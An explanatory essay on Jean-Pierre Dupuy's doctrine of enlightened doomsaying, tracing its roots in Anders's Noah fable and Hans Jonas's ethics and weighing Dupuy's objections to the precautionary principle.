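# Enlightened doomsaying: Jean-Pierre Dupuy on fated catastrophe, prophecy and the machine

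## What is enlightened doomsaying, and who proposed it?

Enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*) is a doctrine about disasters that people may bring on themselves, such as nuclear war or catastrophic climate change. The French engineer and philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, born in 1941, set it out in a 2002 book. He holds that people fail to act on what they know about such a disaster because they do not believe it, and that they can come to believe it only by treating the disaster as a fixed part of the future. The aim of treating it as fixed is to prevent it. This seems contradictory, but Dupuy has argued for more than twenty years that it is a paradox with a solution.

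### Noah in mourning

Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* starts from a fable by Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher who wrote and campaigned against the atomic bomb. In the fable, Noah has grown tired of announcing a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which custom allows only to a man mourning his wife or a beloved child, and walks into the city. A small crowd gathers, and someone asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have died and that his listeners are the dead. Greatly amused, they ask when this happened, and he says it happened tomorrow. He explains to the confused crowd that the day after tomorrow the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. Then he goes home, washes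 off the ashes and enters his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". Later a roofer arrives, tells them it is raining over the mountains, and makes the same offer.

The fable comes from *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972), a collection of Anders's essays, lectures and manifestos on the bomb. In *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, a rereading of that book, Dries and Walker (2023) explain why Noah mourns in advance. Anders thought that a war that killed everyone would kill the dead a second time, because nobody would be left to remember them. Any mourning therefore has to happen beforehand. He gave this task to people he called "prophylactic apocalypticists", who imagine themselves after the end solely in order to postpone it.

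In Anders's fable, Noah has warned people for years that a flood is coming. He walks into the city with no new information, but this time he talks about the flood as if it were over, and two of his listeners turn up with tools. Dupuy takes from the fable this change of tense, from "it may happen" to "it will have happened". The story is not evidence that the change works, because Anders invented the listeners' response. It also doesn't quite match the doctrine that Dupuy builds on it, because nobody prevents the flood. The ark can only make false Noah's statement that his listeners are dead.

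A Noah who finds helpers still faces what Dupuy describes as a dilemma. If the catastrophe comes, the warning was useless, and people don't thank the prophet for being right; they may even accuse him of causing the catastrophe. If it doesn't come, they ridicule him as a Cassandra. Dupuy finds the comparison unjust, because the Cassandra of Greek myth foretold the truth and nobody heeded her, whereas a disaster may fail to arrive because somebody heeded the warning. Anders's own reputation suffered in this way. Dries and Walker think his alarms faded partly because the apocalypse he had warned of did not come.

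Dupuy approvingly quotes an answer to the mockers from Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), which sets out an ethics for the technological age, Jonas observed that people prophesy doom in order to avert it. He wrote that deriding the alarmists afterwards, because things did not turn out so badly, would therefore be "the height of injustice", and that having been wrong "may have been their merit".

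The "may" in that sentence is important. Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam is about to fail. The town pays to reinforce the dam, and it holds. Perhaps the engineer has saved several thousand lives, or perhaps the old dam was sound and the work was unnecessary. The dam would be standing in either case, so its survival does not show whether the warning was right. Jonas's remark is a fair defence of an alarmist whose warning worked, but an alarmist who was mistaken can use it too.

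### Predictions that change what they predict

The town needs a counterfactual to tell the two engineers apart. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If you had not braked, you would have hit the cyclist." Nobody observes that collision, but a passenger who knows the speed and the distance can be quite sure it would have happened. The townspeople can't be as sure, but they can gather evidence by taking samples from the old wall or looking at a dam of the same design that nobody reinforced.

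Dupuy puts every preventive warning in this class. Someone who announces a disaster in order to prevent it claims to know only what would happen if nobody acted, so he is not, strictly speaking, making a prediction. If preventive measures succeed, the disaster remains something that could have happened but did not.

A warning that succeeds in this way is a self-defeating prophecy, one that fails to come true because people act on it. Dupuy's everyday example is the traffic report. A radio station tells drivers that the ring road will be jammed at six o'clock, with the obvious, if unadmitted, aim of sending some of them another way. If enough of them listen, the ring road is clear at six, and a driver who ignored the report will conclude that the station was wrong. A grimmer example is the killer judge, whom Dupuy finds in Voltaire's *Zadig* (1747) and in Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority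 Report" (1956). The judge kills people because it is written that they will commit a crime. Their deaths prevent the crimes, so the judge cannot cite those crimes in his defence.

Other predictions, called self-fulfilling prophecies, come true because people act on them. A rumour that a bank is about to run out of money leads depositors to withdraw their savings, and the bank then runs out of money. Self-fulfilling prophecies can also serve a good purpose. In a paper for a conference at Stanford in April 2005, Dupuy gave as his best example the French system of economic planning as Pierre Massé once conceived it. Drawing on the economist Roger Guesnerie, he wrote that the system aimed to produce, through research and consultation, a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to act on it. A steelmaker who believes the plan's figure for car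 production builds the furnace that the car industry will need, and carmakers then have the steel to produce roughly the planned number of cars.

Some predictions partly fulfil and partly defeat themselves. If an authority everyone trusts announces that the stock market will crash on the first of March, traders will sell at once and the market will crash on the day of the announcement. The prediction causes the crash but makes its own date wrong. Dupuy concludes that no one can correctly predict in public when a financial bubble will burst. He attributes this to logic rather than to any weakness of economics, since better data would not help.

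Massé's planners had an easier job than Noah because they described a future that people wanted, so belief in the plan helped it succeed. Noah needs people to believe in a future that they will then do everything to prevent, and the more of them believe him, the less likely he is to be right. He could avoid this problem by warning only that they will drown if they do not build, but Dupuy objects that people can agree with such a conditional and still do nothing. He thinks that a future presented as one possibility among several does not seem real to them, and that they do not fear what is not real. He therefore wants Noah to keep speaking of the flood as something that "will have been", and people to build the ark all the same. This requires an unfamiliar picture of time, which he calls projected time, in which the future is fixed and the past reacts to it. It also requires a small reservation,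 that people's actions will keep the catastrophe away "barring an accident".

### An engineer who turned to philosophy

Dupuy came to these questions from mathematics. According to his Stanford University faculty page, he studied at the École polytechnique, the French state's elite engineering school, from 1960 to 1962, and at the École des Mines in Paris from 1964 to 1966. In *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, his answers to a history journal's questionnaire, Dupuy (2009) complained that his teachers at the Polytechnique took no interest in the paradoxes and quarrels of science and cared only how deftly students handled equations. He wrote that this is why he did not become a physicist. He traced his passion for metaphysics, and above all for the nature of time, to Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which he saw at seventeen. In it, a man loves a woman who does not exist. When the woman who has been playing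 her sees that nothing will remain of their love, it is, for Dupuy, as if the future had cancelled the past, which is very similar to what Noah tells the crowd about the flood.

In 1982 Dupuy and Jean-Marie Domenach founded a research centre at the Polytechnique, the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA), with encouragement from Dupuy's former teacher Jean Ullmo, a physicist turned economist. In the interview *Je n'ai eu qu'un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m'ennuyer* ("I have had only one guide in my intellectual life: not to get bored"), Dupuy (2013) recalled CREA as the cradle of cognitive science in France and the place where French research on the political philosopher John Rawls began. He regretted never getting its psychologists of reasoning to work with its economists of rationality. From the mid-1980s he also taught at Stanford for one quarter of each year.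 Catastrophe became a main subject of his research and teaching only in 2001, when he was sixty. He describes his position on it as a third one, beyond both fatalism and complacency. A biographical note at Artepensamento, a Brazilian essay collection, lists him as the first chair of the ethics committee of France's nuclear safety authority.

He is open about his debts.

- Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial society, gave him the first impulse for the claim that the modern model of development carries the seeds of its own destruction, as the journal Futuribles noted when it introduced a review of the 2002 book by Benjamin Delannoy.
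- René Girard, a literary critic and anthropologist, supplied the theory of mimetic desire, on which people want things because others want them. Dupuy credits Girard and Illich together with breaking his attachment to the positivism of the Polytechnique.
- From Jonas he has the conviction that an ethics for the future needs a metaphysics, an account of what is real, and in particular of whether the future is.
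- Anders gave him Noah.
- Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese-born American and one of the founders of cybernetics, brought him to the study of systems that organize themselves.

Dupuy has written some forty books, by the count of the French foresight journal Futuribles, and a few of them are relevant here. *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994) is a history of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and of the meetings in the 1940s and 1950s that gave rise to it. English versions followed in 2000, as *The Mechanization of the Mind*, and in 2009. *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) is the founding statement of the doctrine. Its subtitle, *Quand l'impossible est certain*, means "when the impossible is certain", and it was translated into English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* appeared in 2005. His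 book on nuclear deterrence came out in French in 2019 under a title that means "the war that cannot take place", and in English as *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023). The change from "cannot" to "must not" softens the paradox in the French title. In *Vertiges* (2025), Dupuy recounts his intellectual life through the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, and returns from chapter to chapter to the idea of the fixed point, a prediction that still comes true after people have heard it and reacted to it.

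A conjecture by von Foerster connects Dupuy's history of cybernetics to his theory of catastrophe. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the 2002 book, Childs suggests that the passage on this conjecture may be the book's most important. Von Foerster proposed that the more rigidly the members of a group depend on one another, the more the group will seem to them to have a movement of its own that they cannot control. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver can do only what the car in front permits, so the jam seems to have a will of its own, although it consists only of drivers. Dupuy sees large technical systems the same way. Small early accidents feed back on themselves and grow until the system has taken a direction that nobody chose and that could easily have been different, but that looks like fate from the inside. He worries about disasters that people make together without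 wanting them and then regard as something that is happening to them. With enlightened doomsaying, he uses the same illusion deliberately, asking people to treat a future of their own making as destiny and to organize themselves against it.

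## Why does knowledge of a coming catastrophe not lead to action?

Governments that are slow to deal with a danger often say that scientists have not proved it yet. Under the precautionary principle, a legal rule against this excuse, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave or irreversible harm. Dupuy thinks the rule addresses the wrong obstacle. The last of his three objections to it is that people do not act because they do not believe what they know. Enlightened doomsaying starts from this objection.

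### A rule with several wordings

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, the published version of his 2005 Stanford paper, Dupuy attacks a sentence stating that "the absence of certainties", given what science knows at the time, "must not delay the adoption of effective and proportionate preventive measures" against grave and irreversible harm to the environment, at a cost the economy can bear. He wrongly attributes it to the Maastricht treaty of 1992, which founded the European Union. Article 130r of that treaty bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. The sentence comes from the Barnier law, a French environmental statute of February 1995, which Godard and Lagadec (2003) quote in full in *Crises et précaution*. Dupuy (2003) had credited it correctly in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé*. The error matters a little because the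 French wording is narrower than some others. It requires damage that is both grave and irreversible, while the Rio Declaration of 1992 refers to "serious or irreversible" damage.

The precautionary principle has had constitutional rank in France since March 2005, through Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment. The article requires public authorities to assess the risk and take "provisional and proportionate" measures, and it omits the Barnier law's clause about acceptable cost. While the bill was pending, Dupuy (2004) wrote in *Les rêves de la raison* that he had no settled opinion on whether the principle belonged in the constitution. But he objected to the phrase "certain risk of damage" in a draft, which he found repetitive, since a risk already implies damage, and contradictory, since a risk is not certain. The enacted article does not contain the phrase.

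The change of rank seems to have had modest effects. Opponents had warned that it would obstruct research and new technology, and supporters had hoped that it would make officials handle risks with more discipline, but neither had happened by early 2010. The Maastricht provision is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which still does not define the principle. The European Commission explained its interpretation in a communication of February 2000.

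### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Dupuy's first objection is that the precautionary principle treats uncertainty as missing knowledge. He starts from a report that the biologist Philippe Kourilsky and the jurist Geneviève Viney gave the French prime minister in November 1999, published as *Le principe de précaution* (2000). The report assigns known risks to prevention and "potential" risks to precaution. Dupuy thinks "potential" is the wrong word, because a known risk can also be potential. Insurers know how often cars skid, but a driver's risk of skidding is still potential until the car skids. Kourilsky and Viney mean conjectural risks, which may not exist at all.

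This brings back a distinction in economics that Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately proposed in 1921, between risk, where observed frequencies supply a probability, and uncertainty, where they do not. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage did away with the distinction. In his theory, a probability expresses the coherence of a person's own choices rather than any regularity in nature, so a person who is uncertain about something can always put a number on it.

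Suppose a firm wants to sell a new solvent. Its toxicologists think there is a 50% chance that the solvent is harmless and a 50% chance that it will make one user in a hundred seriously ill. A given user's chance of illness is then ½ × 1/100, or one in two hundred. Hospital records show that an older solvent makes one user in two hundred seriously ill. On Savage's approach, users of the two solvents face the same risk, and precaution differs from prevention only in relying on poorer data. Dupuy concludes that applying the precautionary principle usually amounts to a glorified cost-benefit analysis.

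His further claim that risk economists cannot see any essential difference between precaution and prevention goes too far. Godard and Lagadec describe a model by the economists Gollier, Jullien and Treich in which scientific uncertainty, unlike pure chance, shrinks as knowledge improves. A study next year may show whether the new solvent is harmless, but no study will show which users of the old one will fall ill. This gives the firm a reason to hold back the new solvent at first, and that reason does not apply to the old one. Dupuy's best answer is that research can also increase uncertainty by uncovering unsuspected complications.

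Dupuy argues that some uncertainty would remain however much research people did. His example is a die. Its fall obeys deterministic laws, but tiny differences in the throw change the result, so only an infinitely powerful calculator could predict it. Because no research programme will ever turn humans into such calculators, Dupuy calls this uncertainty objective, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which concerns what somebody happens not to know yet. In his view, a future catastrophe is also objectively uncertain, and it is harder to handle than a die because it happens only once, so nobody can work out a frequency from repeated cases.

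He gives three reasons for putting catastrophes in this class. The first is that ecosystems can absorb a lot of damage and then change abruptly when they pass a threshold. A clear lake may take in fertilizer for years with little visible effect, and then turn green and murky. Far from the threshold, a cost-benefit analysis has no costs to count, and close to it all that matters is not crossing. Dupuy adds that nobody knows where the thresholds are. This seems to count against his argument, because ecologists can look for thresholds, so not knowing where they are is a lack of knowledge. The example does show that a long period without visible damage is poor evidence of safety.

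The second reason is positive feedback in technical systems, which amplifies small early accidents until the outcome looks like fate. For example, when two incompatible video recorders go on sale in the same week, buyers prefer the one their neighbours own, because they can borrow tapes. If the first dozen customers happen to choose one machine, the next hundred have a reason to do the same, and a few years later shops no longer stock the other. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the quality of the machines.

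The third is logical. Nobody can predict an event that depends on future knowledge, because the prediction would require having that knowledge now. A physicist in 1890 could not have forecast the theory of relativity without discovering it. The argument is sound, but it covers fewer catastrophes than Dupuy needs it to. It rules out forecasting the inventions that may make climate change better or worse, but not forecasting what a given quantity of carbon dioxide will do.

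The objection is strongest when people do not know that they are ignorant. Dupuy compares this kind of ignorance to the blind spot of the eye, where people see nothing and do not notice. It violates a standard axiom of epistemic logic, which holds that if I do not know something, I know that I do not know it. When manufacturers began to put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, nobody was wondering about the ozone layer. A precautionary rule applies only where there is doubt, so officials could not have known that they should apply one.

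Olivier Godard, the economist who wrote the half of *Crises et précaution* on precaution, concedes this. He places the precautionary principle between ignorance and established risk, and accepts that it can do nothing about ignorance. Dupuy has therefore found a real limit to the principle, though its defenders had set the same limit.

### What a bet leaves out

Dupuy's second objection is that the principle treats decisions as if they were bets, and so leaves out what philosophers call moral luck. He begins with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third are white. You bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random. You should bet on black, because at even stakes of one euro it wins you 33 cents a draw on average (⅔ − ⅓), while white loses you as much. If the ball is white, you lose a euro, but you were still right to bet on black and should do it again, because what you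 learn afterwards has no effect on whether the bet was rational.

Dupuy argues that moral judgment does not work like this. A man who knows he has drunk too much drives home in the rain, brakes late at a red light and skids past the pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child there, the law and other people will judge him much more harshly than if the crossing had been empty, although he drove the same way in both cases. Even a sober driver who did nothing wrong will look back on the evening differently if a child has died.

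The third example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A painter, whom Williams calls Gauguin, leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to paint masterpieces there. Williams argues that only success could justify the decision, and success depends partly on luck. When he leaves, no one can say whether he is right. Dupuy thinks humanity is in Gauguin's position. It has chosen a path of technical development that may end in irreversible catastrophe, and only the outcome will settle whether the choice was defensible. But people can already foresee that their descendants will judge them by the outcome, and they can make sure those descendants never have to say "too late".

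Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, admits that moral luck has a bad reputation. He recalls that Adolf Eichmann's lawyer said his client had committed the kind of crimes for which winners are decorated and losers are hanged. This is a difficulty for Dupuy's own use of moral luck, because if the outcome alone justifies the choice, then a reckless civilization that happens to survive was right to be reckless, just as a Gauguin who paints masterpieces was right to leave his family.

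The contrast between the urn and the driver is also less sharp than it looks. Dupuy uses the urn to ask whether a decision was rational, and the driver to ask how much blame a man deserves. Someone can hold that the drunk driver decided equally badly whether or not a child was on the crossing, and still hold him responsible for a death only if there was one. Moral luck also doesn't help anyone decide what to do before the outcome is known. A driver who expects people to judge him by the result can only make a bad result less likely, for example by taking a taxi, and an ordinary calculation of risks would lead him to do the same. The objection from moral luck is the weakest of the three as a criticism of a rule for public decisions.

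### Knowing without believing

On 4 August 1914 the French philosopher Henri Bergson learned that Germany had declared war on France. Until that day, he recalled, war had appeared to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". The news horrified him, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily such a terrible thing had gone from abstract to real.

Bergson could have given good reasons for expecting a war, and still did not believe in one. Dupuy thinks this is normal for people facing a catastrophe, and he bases his third and most important objection to the precautionary principle on it. The principle presents scientific doubt as the reason for delay. Dupuy thinks there is often very little doubt, and that any there is serves as "at most an alibi". He points out that before anyone had thought of precaution, governments took no preventive measures against the dangers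 they were sure of, and acted only after the disaster.

Dupuy explains this disbelief by extending to destruction Bergson's idea that an artist creates the possibility of a work at the same time as the work. On this view, *Hamlet* was not possible until Shakespeare wrote it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some people said that the worst horror had now become possible, as if it had not been possible on 10 September. Dupuy agrees that this is an odd thing to say, since common sense holds that whatever happens must have been possible beforehand, but he thinks it accurately describes how people experience catastrophes. They seem impossible until they occur, and soon afterwards they seem ordinary. He notes that less than a month after the attacks, American officials were already reminding the public how grave the attacks had been.

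People have to believe a disaster is possible before they can prevent it. If they do prevent it, it never happens and so still seems impossible. This problem helps explain why people ridicule a prophet of doom whose warning worked, and better science will not solve it.

Dupuy also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which holds that a community tends to recognize a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. For example, a town that can afford new water pipes will readily accept that the old ones contain lead, while a town that lives off a lead smelter will find reasons to question the tests. Dupuy thinks industrial societies are like the smelter town, because taking the threat seriously would mean questioning what they have learned to regard as progress. The journal notice introducing Delannoy's review of the 2002 book compares this to what the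 demographer Alfred Sauvy called "the refusal to see".

The evidence for all this is thin. Bergson's account is one man's memory, published in 1932, after the war had ended, and Dupuy mentions the English researcher's "numerous examples" without giving any. Inaction may also have causes other than disbelief. A government may believe in climate change and still leave expensive emissions cuts to other countries, since it will benefit from their cuts whether or not it makes its own. In the same paper, Dupuy himself blames politicians who think only a few years ahead and experts who keep quiet for fear of causing panic, and both groups may believe the warnings.

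Moreover, if doubt serves as an excuse for inaction, a rule that removes it is useful. A minister can no longer refuse to discuss a suspected danger merely because the studies are incomplete. The objection still holds in one respect, since the rule cannot make him take the danger seriously. He can commission a study that the rule requires without believing that the disaster will happen.

### Proportion and paralysis

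Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Dupuy and others have mistaken it for something more drastic. Godard, in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, describes it as a rule that calls for early action but requires measures to be provisional and proportionate. In *Crises et précaution* he sets out a scale of responses, from monitoring and research, through public information, authorization before sale, incentives and restrictions, to temporary suspension and a permanent ban. How far an authority should go depends on how serious the damage could be, how much safety it wants, what the measure costs and how scientifically plausible the danger is.

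Godard agrees with Kourilsky and Viney that stricter measures need stronger evidence. Some experts and journalists want measures to be stricter the less is known. He thinks this is because they count only a product's possible harms and ignore its benefits. Researchers have studied a new product less, so they have refuted fewer of the terrible hypotheses about it, and it seems more dangerous simply because it is new.

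This partly answers Dupuy's complaint that nobody can fix a proportionate response to an unknown damage, since authorities can start with an inexpensive measure and revise it later. The approach works well for a food additive but less well for a system that shows no sign of trouble until it passes a threshold, because the evidence that would justify a strong measure may arrive too late for the measure to help. An official opinion of March 2000, *Avis n° 2000-01 sur le principe de précaution*, also criticized Kourilsky and Viney's conception of precaution as relatively narrow, though for different reasons, namely that it left no room for sustainable development and did not go far enough to address the public's distrust.

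Godard counters that catastrophism would make choice impossible. In *Crises et précaution*, he criticizes Jonas, who relied on a heuristics of fear, the deliberate imagining of the worst, and forbade any action that might endanger humanity's survival. To obey this prohibition, people must be able to tell apocalyptic actions from harmless ones. But Jonas also held that science can never foresee all the distant consequences of technology. Godard argues that nobody could then show that any action is safe, so the rule would forbid every action and could not help people choose between them.

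The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle. Dupuy finds the principle too timid, whereas Sunstein objects that these versions forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. In a small example from Godard and Lagadec, some food companies refused vegetables from fields where farmers had spread sewage sludge, in case customers were alarmed. The alternative was to dry and burn the sludge, which cost about twice as much and which nobody had shown to be safer.

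French judges have sometimes applied something close to the strong version. In February 2009 the court of appeal in Versailles ordered the removal of a mobile-phone mast because nobody had shown with certainty that it would not harm the neighbours' health. Godard's scale of measures would have allowed several milder steps.

Dupuy's doctrine differs somewhat from the rule that Godard refutes. Dupuy anticipated the objection in 2003, when he wrote that treating a possible catastrophe as certain does not entitle people to turn their slightest fear into a certainty. He meant it as a constraint on what they should count as possible. This separates him from a court that orders a mast taken down on a bare suspicion, but a regulator with a dozen alarming reports still cannot use it to tell which of them describes the future.

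## Is there a duty to imagine the worst?

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Hans Jonas argues that people have a duty to imagine distant disasters and to let themselves be frightened by them. As part of this argument, he says that when we can't tell which forecast is right and the survival of humanity is at stake, we should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. Dupuy accepts much of the argument but finds a contradiction at its start, which he thinks only a new metaphysics can remove.

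### Power without foresight

In *Technology and Responsibility*, an early version of the argument, Jonas (1972) observed that traditional moral rules deal with people who are alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" is about somebody within reach. For most of history this was enough, because a fisherman could not empty the sea, and nobody blamed him for what his honest work might lead to a century later. Morality also required no special knowledge, and Kant held that even a person with no experience of the world could work out his duty.

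The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate over generations and are often irreversible. The engineers who designed the first cheap cars meant to solve a transport problem, but they also helped change the climate. Jonas infers that people with this much power have a duty to find out what their actions will cause. They will never fully succeed, because engineers can build a machine long before anyone can predict all its effects. He therefore adds that people must recognize their ignorance and treat it as a reason for restraint.

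### Fear as a means of discovery

Restraint requires some idea of what to protect. Jonas thinks that people recognize an evil more easily than a good, and that they often learn what they value only when they might lose it. He calls the deliberate use of fear to discover what we value the "heuristics of fear". He thinks Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugs and conditioning keep everyone content, is useful in this way. A reader who recoils from Huxley's citizens learns that she wants more from human life than contentment, even if she could not have said so before.

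The novel can teach her this without being a likely forecast. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* that Jonas uses imagined cases as illustrations rather than proofs, so a principle can be certain even if the forecast that revealed it is not. Jonas still wants scientists to supply the cases, through a "comparative futurology" that works out the possible long-range effects of technology.

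People who have pictured a distant evil have a second duty, to let it move them. People fear a violent death without trying to, and Jonas thought this fear might be enough to prevent a nuclear war. He worried more about slow disasters, such as pollution and the exhaustion of resources, whose victims will mostly be strangers not yet born. Fear on their behalf is "a spiritual sort of fear" that people have to cultivate.

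Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, compares Jonas's demand that people be afraid with a 2019 speech at Davos in which the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg told adults that she wanted them to panic. Such demands sound odd because people can't panic at will, and under the widely held principle that "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ferguson responds with Aristotle's view that fear comes from a mental image of a coming evil, and that people can form images when they wish. Jonas can therefore reasonably demand that people imagine the evil. A father cannot simply decide to fear the pond at the end of his garden, but he can picture his small daughter walking towards it, and the fear will probably follow.

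Foddai's *Euristica della paura e vincolo dell'incertezza* also defends Jonas against critics who accuse him of basing ethics on irrational feeling. It argues that Jonas treats fear as a form of cognition. Jonas warned that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear. He called the heuristics of fear a useful first word in the search for the good, but surely not the last.

### What nobody may stake

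Jonas worded his imperative in several ways. The shortest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In another, he tells people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasts it with Kant's categorical imperative, under which you may act only on a rule that everyone could follow without contradiction. A generation could decide, without contradiction, to live splendidly and be the last. Jonas forbids this, so his imperative needs support from something other than logic. He addresses it to public policy, since one person's private actions hardly affect the future of the species.

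Jonas argues that humanity as a whole must be protected because without it there would be no duties of any kind. Survivors of most disasters can repair the damage or avoid making the same mistake, but extinction would leave nobody who could have an obligation. He concludes that people must never gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". Suppose a new technology had a 99% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 1% chance of killing everyone. For Jonas, no gain would be large enough to justify the risk, whereas an economist might ask how large it would have to be. The word "essence" extends the ban to technologies, such as genetic redesign, that might leave people alive but take away what makes their lives human.

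The ban depends on the claim that there ought to be human beings. In 1972 Jonas conceded that he could no more prove this than prove that a world is better than no world. In the book he tried to derive it from biology, arguing that living things have purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that only humans can take responsibility for other living things. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that this argument "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Most people share the preference, so the weakness probably matters less in politics than in philosophy.

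### An obligation that nobody can meet

Dupuy sees a dilemma in the gap between power and foresight. When the stakes are this high, he argues, people must judge their technological choices by the consequences, so they must foresee those consequences. But the complex processes that make foresight urgent also make it impossible. Since "ought" implies "can", people cannot have a duty to foresee the unforeseeable, yet Dupuy insists that they have this duty.

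Jonas's lecture contains a simpler solution. People can have a duty to investigate as far as they can, and to hold back where they can't foresee the outcome, and both duties are possible to fulfil. Similarly, a driver in thick fog has no duty to see through it, but she does have a duty to slow down. Dupuy could reply, as he does to defenders of the precautionary principle, that the driver slows down only because she believes there may be something in the fog.

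Dupuy's own solution is projected time, the metaphysics he thinks an ethics of the future needs. He wants it to replace the common assumption that because people are free to act otherwise, the future is not yet real. On this assumption, the statement "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false today, because John could still choose not to pay. The future then contains nothing yet that anyone could know or fear. Dupuy calls the inference from free will to an unreal future a fallacy, and thinks people can be free even if the future is fixed.

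Even if that metaphysics is coherent, it does not remove the dilemma as he states it. Someone can believe that the future is as real as the past and still not know what it contains, just as there is presumably a fact about what Napoleon ate on his tenth birthday that nobody knows. Someone still has to make the forecast that Dupuy's metaphysics may help people believe.

### Strangers who do not exist yet

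Dupuy also rejects the common idea that people must answer to future generations for what they do. Those generations are anonymous and purely potential, and he thinks nobody will ever take a personal interest in their happiness. He repeats an astronomers' joke about a man who asks, after a lecture, when the sun will burn the earth to a crisp. The man is relieved to hear the answer is six billion years, because he thought the lecturer had said six million.

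Dupuy's philosophical example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls derives justice from an agreement among people who can benefit one another, and he gives priority to the worst-off. Neither idea works well between generations. People today can leave their descendants a railway, but the descendants can't give them anything in return. If each generation is richer than the one before, the first is the worst-off, yet it has to start saving for the rest. Under a rule that favours the worst-off, it would save nothing, and its successors would stay poor. Rawls saw the problem and dealt with savings separately, but Dupuy finds this provision vague. Kant had also been puzzled that history seemed like the building of a house that only the last generation would live in.

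The difficulty about the worst-off assumes that later generations will be better off than earlier ones. If a catastrophe is coming, later generations will be the worst-off, and Rawls's priority for the worst-off would favour them without paradox. Dupuy's argument works better for extinction, which leaves no descendants for a theory of justice to favour.

Dupuy concludes that the duty is to ourselves, here and now. In Dante's *Inferno*, a damned soul explains that the dead will lose their awareness when "the portal of the future" closes. Dupuy thinks if people closed it themselves, they would destroy the meaning of human history, including everything earlier generations had done. A scholar who spends thirty years on a dictionary for later readers can understand this without knowing any of them.

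Jonas asks people to fear a disaster that may happen. Dupuy prefers the grief of Anders's Noah, who mourns the disaster as if it had already happened. Dupuy finds a similar reversal of time in a saying he describes as Amerindian, that our children lend us the earth. He suggests that if people imagine receiving the earth from the future, they may establish the reciprocity that Rawls's theory lacks.

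Dupuy's break with Jonas is smaller than it looks. An essay in Philosophy World Democracy quotes Jonas as holding that responsibility for the future must be independent of rights and of reciprocity. Jonas based this responsibility on an "Idea of Man", not on the claims of particular unborn people. But he also wanted people to feel for those who will suffer, and Dupuy thinks people will never really feel this.

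Dupuy's version has trouble explaining what would be wrong with a catastrophe that left a few million people alive in misery. The future would still be open and somebody would remember the past, so the loss of history's meaning could not be the whole reason. The obvious reason is that it would be terrible for those people, but Dupuy has given up the idea of a duty to them.

### Pascal's wager in reverse

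The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs a finite stake. Jonas's rule seems to apply the same reasoning to an infinite loss. If the end of humanity is infinitely bad, then any action with a probability *p* above zero of causing it has an infinite expected loss, *p* × ∞. A risk of one in a trillion then counts as much as a risk of one in two. Anyone could block a new vaccine by imagining how it might lead to extinction, and someone else could overturn that decision by imagining a plague that the vaccine would have stopped. Godard makes a very similar complaint, that Jonas's prohibition would forbid every action.

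A defender of Jonas can reply that he isn't multiplying probabilities by harms. According to *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019), the mere possibility of the worst case is enough for Jonas, whatever its probability. This makes him less like Pascal, but it makes the veto even easier to use.

A better answer starts from Jonas's target, which *technology philosophy and faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, identifies as "unlimited trust in technological progress" and the assumption that humanity's lot must be improved no matter what. A rule against risking humanity to improve its lot need not forbid taking a risk to save it. Similarly, a patient may reasonably accept an operation that could kill him if he is already dying, but should not accept the same odds for cosmetic surgery.

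That still leaves the problem of fanciful objections to ordinary improvements. An imagined disaster need only be possible to help people discover what they value, as it does for Huxley's readers. But a ban on an actual technology requires, at the very least, a mechanism for the disaster that scientists take seriously. Jonas's call for a science of prediction suggests that he wanted to filter out implausible disasters, but his ban on gambling with humanity sets no threshold for how plausible a disaster must be.

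### Who would enforce it?

Elected governments respond to the people who can vote for them, and Jonas complained that the unborn have no lobby. In the book he compared Marxist and capitalist states as guardians of the future. In theory, the Marxist state had a planned economy, the power to impose unpopular measures and a morality of sacrifice. But according to the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that Marxist regimes were in practice also captivated by economic gain and technology. Jonas nevertheless thought that an ecological emergency might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny". It might even have to deceive the public for a good purpose, as Plato's "noble lie" does. The political scientist Kerry Whiteside concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to ecological authoritarianism.

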